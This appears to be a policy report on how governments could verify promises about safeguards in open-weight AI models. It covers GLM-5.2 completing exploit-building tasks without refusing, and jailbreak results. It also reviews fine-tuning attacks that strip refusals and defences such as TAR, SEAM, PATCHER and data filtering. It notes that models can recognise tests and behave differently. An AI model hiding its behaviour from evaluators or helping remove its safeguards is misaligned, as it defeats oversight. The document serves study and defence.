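Tests that use single questions poorly reflect how people use these models for cyber work. A model connected to tools can work for hours, writing a command, running it and choosing the next one based on the result. Testers therefore have to check whether the model still refuses when the harmful work is spread over hundreds of small technical steps.

CAISI used ExploitBench, a public test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. For the refusal test, CAISI ran ten of these tasks, allowed up to 300 messages on each, and counted how many the model completed before it or its filters stopped the work. GLM-5.2 did not refuse at any point in the ten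 tasks.

Ten tasks are few, but they are enough here because GLM-5.2 refused none of them. A model that refused half of all such tasks would have less than one chance in a thousand of producing that result. Reversing the formula for a clean test gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/10), so with 95 percent confidence GLM-5.2 complies with at least 74 percent of tasks of this kind. All ten tasks concern one piece of software, so this bound may not hold for other kinds of task.

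GLM-5.2's help was also less useful than a stronger model's would have been. It earned 21 percent of the ExploitBench points, against 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was tested with its system-level safeguards switched off, in a version the public can't get, while anyone with enough computing power can run GLM-5.2. The gap may also be short-lived. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives a score of 54 percent for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released two months after GLM-5.2. That is a large jump, though the two models' scores may come from different setups. Kimi K3, another Chinese model that outperformed GLM-5.2, also attempted exploit development when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it together.

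### Requests with no agreed right answer

GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it helped with every exploit when the request didn't state one. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when requests lack "overtly malicious framing". A criminal can leave out the purpose, so a safeguard that relies on users stating it mostly stops people who are careless or honest about what they want.

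Whether these results break a promise depends on its wording. GLM-5.2 would have met a promise by China that its models would refuse most openly malicious cyber requests, but not a promise that they would refuse to build working exploits, since it built them ten times out of ten. On biology, it would have met a promise to do better than other Chinese models but not a promise to match the American ones.

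The exploit tasks are the hard case because officials could reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse them. An American official could say that a program that takes over a browser is a weapon. A Chinese official could answer that security staff routinely write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is and whether the repair works. eWeek reports that, alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had documented in 269 open-source projects. Even *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a strongly critical analysis by a competitor, accepts that such abilities also help defenders. Hugging Face's trouble with American models that summer had already shown that refusals can hinder defenders.

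More testing won't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept that the model built the exploit. An inspector can, however, request the same technical task with a stated criminal purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a stated defensive purpose. Negotiators could use the results to judge how much the safeguards depend on misusers admitting their intent, and how much defensive work stricter safeguards would block. They would then have to list the tasks that a model must refuse whatever the stated purpose. They might easily agree to include sabotaging a water company's control system, but probably not exploiting a browser flaw that already has a patch.

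### Hosted and downloaded versions

All of these results come from running the model weights alone. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services could give different results, "especially for security and safeguards evaluations".

The best measurement of how much difference a hosted model's extra guardrails make comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation. It runs what it describes as China's first third-party platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models, including misuse. In November 2026 it published a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with and without these guardrails. The model broke safety rules much more often without them. The guardrails raised its robustness against attacks by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk, with the largest gain in biology.

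Concordia AI also used adaptive jailbreaks, where the attacker adjusts each attempt to the model's earlier replies. These lowered the safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points. The published summary compares the model with two other Chinese open models and one closed American model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and finds that, with guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open ones. If DeepSeek quoted that finding to support a promise about open models, the statement would be true of its service, but the other side would learn very little from it about the downloadable model.

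Some American officials will wrongly dismiss the test because DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it. The fee was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome, DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings, and several of the findings are unflattering. The method of access is a better reason for caution. Concordia AI describes its work as black-box testing through an API, the connection through which programs send requests to a hosted model. It could see the model's replies but not the weights that produced them. A government that doesn't trust DeepSeek would want to repeat the unguarded half of the test on weights it had downloaded itself, which is possible where the weights are public.

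DeepSeek seems to have accepted that a downloadable model should be judged by how it behaves without external filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports on a policy the company published on 3 December. Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek will remove the external filters and test the model again for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. The model cards published with future releases will state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish. If the cards include scores and test settings, foreign testers will finally have refusal results to reproduce, but the policy doesn't promise those details. It also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers.

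The American results also mix hosted and downloaded models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with the companies' filters running, and tested the Chinese models with no filters. This fairly compares how helpful a criminal would find each product, but not how well each model was trained to refuse, and none of the American models in that part of the assessment was open-weight. A Chinese negotiator would be right to object if Washington used those figures to show that American developers keep a promise about open models and Chinese developers don't. To check that, CAISI would have to test gpt-oss or Gemma 4 in the same way as GLM-5.2, and Beijing could run the same test itself.

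### Comparing one test with another

Earlier evaluations rarely measure the same thing, so a government would struggle to use them to tell whether a rival's safeguards are improving.

| Published | Tester | Model | What it measured about misuse refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American reference models |
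| December 2025 | CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | Nothing; it covered abilities, political censorship and adoption |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nothing; it covered abilities and cost |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Refused most overt cyber requests, with or without a public jailbreak, but none of ten exploit tasks |
| September 2026 | Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time |
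| November 2026 | Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Adaptive jailbreaks lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 |

Z.ai's safeguards may have weakened between July and September, but the two rows in the table can't establish that because the tests and models differed. CAISI used public jailbreaks and requests with a stated malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, tested a different model with their own simulated attacks. They also report that the same attacks failed against Claude, but Claude had its safeguards in place, so the comparison is again between a protected product and an open one. According to eWeek, Z.ai said that it had added safeguards to make GLM-5.3 reject malicious requests and that only vetted security partners would get its sensitive exploit features. Z.ai can restrict those features to vetted partners only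 on its own service.

Running GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 side by side on both sets of attacks would answer the question in a few days. This is possible because an open-weight model, unlike a hosted one, remains available after its developer replaces it. A government that keeps every release it tests, along with the exact requests and settings, can check a disputed trend at any time.

Reports of a single evaluation can give different figures. CAISI's announcement of its 2025 DeepSeek results gives a compliance rate of 94 percent for R1-0528, which it calls the company's most secure model. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models complied in 95 to 100 percent of tests with public jailbreaks, and American models in 5 to 12 percent. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion piece by a former State Department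 official, says that one DeepSeek model met every request for help with hacking and online scams. All three may be accurate for different models or kinds of request, but a diplomat who accuses a rival of "100 percent compliance" gives it an easy reply if the official figure is 94 percent.

Most of these results also leave out the effect of language. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive questions, the model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but 7 percent in English. This test measured censorship, and misuse refusals may not follow the same pattern, but it shows that a model's trained behaviour can differ several-fold between languages. An American test in English and a Chinese test in Chinese could therefore contradict each other on the same model file, even if both governments reported honestly. The agreed requests should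 be written in both languages, and the promised limit should apply in each.

The time taken to publish results also varies. CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 findings on 17 July, a month after the model's release. According to an account in Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leadership hesitated. By then, anyone who wanted the model could already have downloaded it. Testing takes days or weeks, so an agreement could reasonably set a deadline for raising a complaint.

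### How a weak test makes a model look safe

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out the most a model can do. If they do it badly, a dangerous model can pass. In a tool-based task, for example, the harness may fail, or the testers may stop the model after too few steps. The model then produces no exploit, and a reader may wrongly credit its safeguards. CAISI reduces this risk by counting refusals separately from failures. A report on a rival's model should always do the same, because a better harness can turn a failure into a success within a week, even if the model's refusal behavior hasn't changed.

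When independent testers agree, that is good evidence that neither has made a serious mistake. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 equal to Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, and CAISI found the two equal in overall cyber ability. These assessments include no comparable published check of GLM-5.2's refusals by a second government. Refusal results need a second check more than capability results do, because they depend heavily on how requests are worded and how responses are graded.

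A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Concordia AI checked the logs of its DeepSeek evaluation and found frequent signs of this on two well-known tests, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance. Both concern loss of control, and the published summary doesn't report the same problem for misuse requests. But it could easily occur there too if the testers used a well-known list of harmful prompts that was in the training data. Someone with the weights can reword the requests, read the model's written reasoning and check whether its answers change when a prompt looks less like a test.

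Nearly all of these errors make the model look safer than it is. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2 "through prompting alone". It tested every model with its refusal training intact, so the results don't show how much work it would take to remove that training.

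## Training methods meant to make safeguards survive modification

A developer can make a model's safeguards harder to remove by training it to resist later fine-tuning, or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Resistance to fine-tuning could support a promise that refusals survive a specified amount of tampering (commitment 2). Leaving material out could support a promise that the model lacks specified knowledge (commitment 3).

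### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared models that never learned about dangerous biology with models that learned about it but then had that knowledge suppressed. They trained the first group on text that excluded the topic. They trained the second on unfiltered text and then applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a chosen topic. Both groups did badly on questions about dangerous biology.

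The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly recovered their ability to answer the questions, while the others did no better than before. Since the Wikipedia text hadn't taught them the answers, the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge before this fine-tuning.

An inspector could run the same test on a rival's model by fine-tuning it on harmless text. If dangerous knowledge returns, the developer had only suppressed it, and a claim that the model lacks it is false. If the knowledge doesn't return, the claim is more credible, although a stronger attack might still recover it.

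If a state promises that its model lacks virology knowledge, negotiators would also have to limit how much new material an inspector may fine-tune the model on, because any capable model can learn virology from enough papers. Fine-tuning on such papers mostly brings out what a suppressed model already knew, but it gives a filtered model new knowledge.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack during training

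Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) prepares a model for fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR, which builds on a 2023 method by Peter Henderson and colleagues for an older type of language model. At the time, a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights in response to a batch of examples, could undo the safeguards on open models.

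The team used Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. They first gave it an ordinary, removable safeguard against a dangerous topic. Then they repeated this procedure 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on the dangerous topic for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the attacked copy has become.
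3. Work out which small change to the weights would make the attacked copy less harmful, and which would preserve the original model's ordinary abilities.
4. Apply both changes to the original weights and throw the copy away.

Doing step 3 exactly would mean tracing how each change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take too much computing power. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so the developer makes the same change to the original that would improve the attacked copy.

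The procedure tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = *a* × [average of *H*(attack(*θ*)) over the simulated attacks] + *b* × *R*(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the set of weights the developer will publish, and attack(*θ*) is the same set after a simulated attack. *H* measures how harmful the attacked copy is. *R* measures damage to ordinary ability, and rises if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text or if its internal activity on that text drifts from where it started. The constants *a* and *b* set the balance, and the team used 4 and 1 for biology. Without *R*, a developer could get a perfect score by replacing the weights with random noise, which would make the model useless to attackers and customers alike.

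The choice of *H* strongly affected how long the defence lasted. When the team rewarded the model for predicting dangerous text badly after an attack, it learned to make its errors rise sharply during the first few steps of the attack, but the simulated attacker soon recovered. When the team instead rewarded uncertainty about the next word, the defence eventually held for the whole simulated attack.

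The team tested each finished model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most were 500 steps long, and some were of types that the training hadn't included. They measured knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25 percent. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but aren't dangerous themselves. The table compares TAR with RMU, a standard method for making a finished model "unlearn" a topic.

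| Topic | Score with no safeguard | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The attacks restored most of what RMU had suppressed but little of what TAR had suppressed. However, TAR lowered performance on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a company to accept when its competitors publish models without it.

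TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak attempts succeeded 72.5 percent of the time on the ordinary Llama model and 63.9 percent of the time on the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A government's promise of tamper-resistant refusals would therefore mean very little if it were based on this method.

How well the defence worked also depended on how closely a real attack resembled the rehearsed ones. Some attacks succeeded by training only a small set of added weights, or by using unusually large or small steps. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the defences they compared with their own. They called it expensive and delicate, and cited earlier tests in which it struggled against fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

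### Models that break when someone retrains them

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to make a successful attack worthless. Their method, SEAM, adjusts the model until training on harmful examples pushes its weights in roughly the opposite direction to training on ordinary ones. Each step an attacker takes towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. SEAM also includes some unlearning, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model.

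In tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the protection lowered the model's average score on general tests by less than one point. Mild attacks left the model working and still safe. The most aggressive attack cut the average score from about 51 percent to under 30 percent, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

A subtler attack, in which a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest ordinary, came closer to succeeding. The protected model kept its full ability, and its harmfulness score rose to 9.5 percent, just under the 10 percent at which the researchers counted a model as compromised. The unprotected model's score reached 76.6 percent, so SEAM clearly helped. The researchers left to future work attacks that pursue one harmful skill while preserving the rest of the model.

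A model that collapses when attacked still satisfies commitment 2, because a breach requires a method that leaves the model useful. But the collapse does little to stop an attacker, who still has the original file and can start again with gentler settings. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM and found both susceptible.

### Longer simulated attacks

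TAR's simulated attacks are short because the developer has to run new ones for every update to the model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by a team mostly from Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents a procedure called PATCHER that takes less computation. It simulates one 300-step attack, records how far and in which direction the attack moved the weights, and reuses that shift for the next 1,000 training steps. At each of these steps, the model learns to respond safely both as it is and with the shift added. PATCHER runs this cycle 15 times, with a new simulated attack each time.

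The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attackers fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. Afterwards, a model with ordinary safety training answered 56 percent of a standard set of harmful requests, the PATCHER model answered 18 percent, and the team's version of TAR answered 91 percent.

PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training almost disappeared when the harmful examples came from a different collection. Models trained with PATCHER answered 71 percent of requests, compared with 76 percent for ordinary safety training. The advantage also shrank as the attacker used more examples. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but lengthening it further helped little, so more computing power alone probably won't fix these weaknesses.

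PATCHER takes only about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as ordinary safety training. But even its best result here, 18 percent, is far above the 1 percent limit in the earlier example. If negotiators wanted a promise about refusals after fine-tuning that states could keep with today's methods, they would have to accept a high failure rate or a low stated effort.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training text

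Filtering has a better record than suppression, at least for biology. O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI, built a two-stage filter. The first stage searched for keywords, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. About 92 percent of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier then sorted the rest into dangerous documents and harmless biology.

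The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged, about 8 percent of the documents. This also removed many harmless biology documents, but the team preferred that to letting dangerous ones through.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on those topics, whereas fine-tuning had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

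Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.06 percent of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. In a later paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text.

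Getting that text may be the main obstacle. The collection used in these attacks is part of a project that cost over $200,000, including the writing of its test questions, and it contains only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Gathering the dangerous material itself would take expertise that most criminals lack. A promise about a filtered model's tamper resistance should therefore specify both the data and the computing power an attacker is assumed to have. A limit of "$10,000 of computing" would be meaningless if the inspector could use a ready-made library of weapons research.

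The stated effort also depends on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. That figure isn't comparable with the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attacks, because the models, topics and filters differed and *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to questions. Two governments could easily make that comparison by mistake if their agreement specified only "tokens needed to restore the knowledge".

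Glarou and Jaggi's main contribution is combining filtering with suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. Restoring the knowledge then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, but 2 million tokens is still very little text.

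### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but filtered models that also had circuit breaking failed even with the abstract. None of the combinations of defences tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

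The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is persuasive when the user needs a single fact, but less so when the model can compare dozens of papers and explain to a novice why an experiment failed.

Filtering also does little to make a model refuse. When other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A virology technique is a precise fact that appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Being rude or complying with a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from almost any text. If they are right, a developer can use filtering to keep commitment 3 but not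 commitment 2.

The same team also tried adding papers rewritten with incorrect biology to the training text, to make the filtered models' lack of dangerous knowledge harder to reverse. This didn't help either, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because they became familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Half-measures in gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the main published case in which filtering had little effect on a widely used open model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company ran the training text through its existing filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

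To see whether the cut had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same cut. They trained both to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could answer. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite this as a case where filtering failed, and suggest that success may depend on the details of how a developer filters. The result is narrower, because the comparison tests the effect of halving the biology data and doesn't isolate the effect of the hazard filter. It is also unsurprising, since a fact that appears in a thousand documents still appears in about five hundred after a developer removes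 half of them, and a large model can learn it from those.

OpenAI and *Deep Ignorance* could both truthfully report reducing the dangerous biology in their training data, but only *Deep Ignorance* showed a large effect. An official should therefore prefer a promise about the finished model's knowledge to a promise that the developer filtered the training data.

### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, who also include UK AISI researchers, tested filtering on protein language models, where an attacker can easily get the removed data. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to design proteins and predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually publish the weights. Someone could also misuse one to help design a new pathogen.

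The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got bigger.

Fine-tuning on the missing viral sequences then restored nearly everything the models had lost. For the largest model, this took at most $79 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, partly because each training step costs more on a larger model. It is trivial at present, but the team thinks it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

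The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable because most viral sequences are public. Even permitted data helped an attacker, since fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed a third to two-thirds of the original gap, depending on the test.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments may need to control access to the most dangerous biological data as well as to the models. Two states negotiating over open models would then need a second promise, about databases, that they could not verify by testing the models.

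### Why cyber skills are harder to leave out

Filtering training data suits cybersecurity less well than biology because defenders and programmers need the same knowledge of software flaws as attackers. A model trained without any explanation of how a memory error lets an intruder take over a program would write worse code, and programming is one of the main things customers want from these models.

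Casper and colleagues list filtering harmful skills out of training data without losing useful ones as an open problem. Their example is offensive hacking and defensive security, which they consider too "closely intertwined" for filtering to separate reliably. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, study a finer filter that removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They still consider filtering hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. One option they suggest for closed models is to give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. An open developer could publish the filtered weights and keep the full model on its own servers, but defenders who need to run a model privately would then get the weaker version.

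Hacking also depends less than biology on rare facts. OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in both fields. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web access. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had no refusals to remove, web searches were useful only 4 percent of the time, and training on 264 hacking challenges barely improved its performance.

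In the hacking tests, the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Developers have worked hard to fix these weaknesses because they affect every kind of long task, and open models have since become much better at building exploits. No filter can remove persistence or competent tool use without ruining the model for other long tasks.

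TAR's good result on cybersecurity doesn't contradict this, because it comes from multiple-choice questions. A model that fails such questions may still be able to work out an attack by reading code and running commands. An official should be sceptical of any promise that an open model lacks cyber skills unless the model can be tested on real tasks with good tools.

### Who uses these methods

Several American developers say they filter training data. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss, and Maiwald and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out large sets of viral data. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what the leading AI companies had published by 2025 and found that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked that the filter worked.

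Neither group names a Chinese developer that filters out dangerous knowledge, but they didn't set out to survey Chinese companies, so the omission isn't evidence that none do. American companies publish so little about their own filters that the US government is poorly placed to demand more detail from China.

Methods that train a model to resist fine-tuning seem further from use. The experiments with TAR, SEAM and PATCHER all used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion. Wallace and colleagues list such methods among the approaches developers will probably need for future open releases, which suggests that OpenAI didn't use them for gpt-oss. Researchers at Tsinghua, in China, developed PATCHER, but their paper doesn't report that any Chinese company has adopted it. If the two governments signed a demanding version of commitment 2 today,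 developers in both countries would probably have to change how they train their models before either side could comply.

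## Testing how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards

Suppose a developer adopts one of these training methods, and its government promises that the model's refusals will survive $10,000 worth of tampering. To check the promise, an inspector needs to know the least effort at which some method makes the model comply with harmful requests while keeping it capable. Effort can mean money, time, skill or data. If only money counts, the quantity is:

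*E* = the lowest cost of any method that raises the model's harmfulness to at least *h* and preserves at least a share *k* of its ability

Negotiators would choose *h* and *k*. Nobody has a complete list of methods, so the inspector can't calculate *E* and can only try some of them. If a method that costs $500 works, *E* is at most $500 and the promise is false. If that method fails, another cheap one may still work, so tests can only give an upper bound on *E*.

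Establishing a minimum effort for removing the safeguards would take a mathematical proof that covers every method of a given kind. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that removing dangerous information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee a slow recovery. They measure resistance as the number of training steps that the fastest attack in a given family needs.

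In the simplest counterexample, a model multiplies its input by a single weight, and the right answer is the input itself. While the weight is zero, the model always outputs zero, which reveals nothing about the right answer. One training step moves the weight to one, and from then on the model is always right. Real models may well recover more slowly, but showing that the information is gone doesn't prove that they will. For now, inspectors have to attack the model to find out how quickly it recovers.

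### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

In *TamperBench*, the broadest published test of this kind, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, including one protected by TAR, which rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training.

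The team used nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as a business might to adapt it to its own work. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples, and one interferes with its internal activity while it runs.

An attacker has to choose settings, such as how long to train, and a poor choice can make a weak safeguard look strong. The team therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials for each kind of fine-tuning on each model, or 320 trials per model. They didn't repeat the search for the remaining attack because each run cost seven or eight times as much. From each set of trials, they kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 percent.

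A second model scored the harmfulness of each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the reply complied and how specific and convincing it was. Under the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Each model's score is an average, so a score of 0.75 could mean that the model refused a quarter of the requests and answered the rest fully, or that it answered all of them rather vaguely.

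Fine-tuning that teaches the model to obey a jailbreak was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.82 and 0.81 for the two ordinary kinds of harmful fine-tuning. An inspector who didn't know about the jailbreak method would therefore have reached almost the same verdict with an ordinary one.

Among the five defended models, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model and about 10 percent for guessing among the ten options. Part of the drop came from the model failing to give its answer as a letter, and more lenient grading raised its score to 24 percent.

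The team also applied seven defences to each of three models with about 8 billion parameters, producing another 21 defended models. No defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability.

Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. After the team tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, though one Llama model still scored 0.41. Under a full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or more with every version of the two defences the team tuned. A government could perhaps keep a promise that covered only the weak attack and only some models.

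It was no harder to remove the safeguards from larger models. In a smaller set of trials, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 and Qwen3-32B reached 0.88. Both are still small compared with the leading open models of 2026, so the results don't show how much effort the same attacks would take on those.

### Why the ability limit matters

Some attacks stop a model from refusing by damaging it. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10 percent limit and looked for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent. A model in that state may agree to explain how to grow a pathogen and then get the explanation wrong. An inspector who reported this as a broken safeguard would raise a false alarm.

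Low ability can also make a model look resistant. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 for harmfulness and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model's harmful answers were of lower quality. A government could present a weak model's lower score as evidence of a strong safeguard.

Negotiators would also have to choose which ability to measure. When tampering lowered MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10 percent, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming usually fell by as much. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, didn't follow this pattern. A tampered model could therefore lose most of its biology skills while staying within a limit on the loss of general ability, or keep those skills while exceeding the limit. A promise about biological misuse should have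 its own limit, measured on biology tasks.

The 10 percent limit is also fairly tight for a test of this size. A model that scores 45 percent can fall by at most 4.5 points. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. Some of the 40 trials from which an inspector picks the most harmful may therefore have stayed within the limit by luck. Retesting the chosen model on new questions would catch most of these cases and would take very little effort.

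### What designers claim and what outsiders find

Defences usually perform better in their designers' tests than in later attempts by others to break them. Casper and colleagues found in a review that papers on defences often claim resistance to adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. The best result they knew of from tests by outside teams was resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

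Different units may explain some of this gap. A training step in TamperBench covers 16 examples, so several hundred steps of that size would cover several thousand examples. Hossain and colleagues cite the same review but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look much wider.

TamperBench shows that differences in units account for only part of the gap, because defences that had worked in their designers' tests failed when someone else tuned the attack. This can happen without any dishonesty, since a designer picks some plausible attacks and stops when the defence holds, while an outside tester keeps adjusting the attack until it succeeds. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that defences built against fine-tuning also fail against simple methods that involve no further training. An official should give little weight to a durability figure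 until a team with no stake in the defence has tried to break it.

Data filtering, which had the best record of the methods in the previous section, has now had such a test. Rosati and colleagues used a simple rescaling that changes some of a model's weights and leaves every answer the same, apart from tiny rounding errors. But the rescaled model may learn faster or slower during fine-tuning. They tried this on the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, training each for 293 steps on questions about dangerous biology.

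| Model | Correct on the questions used in training | Correct on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

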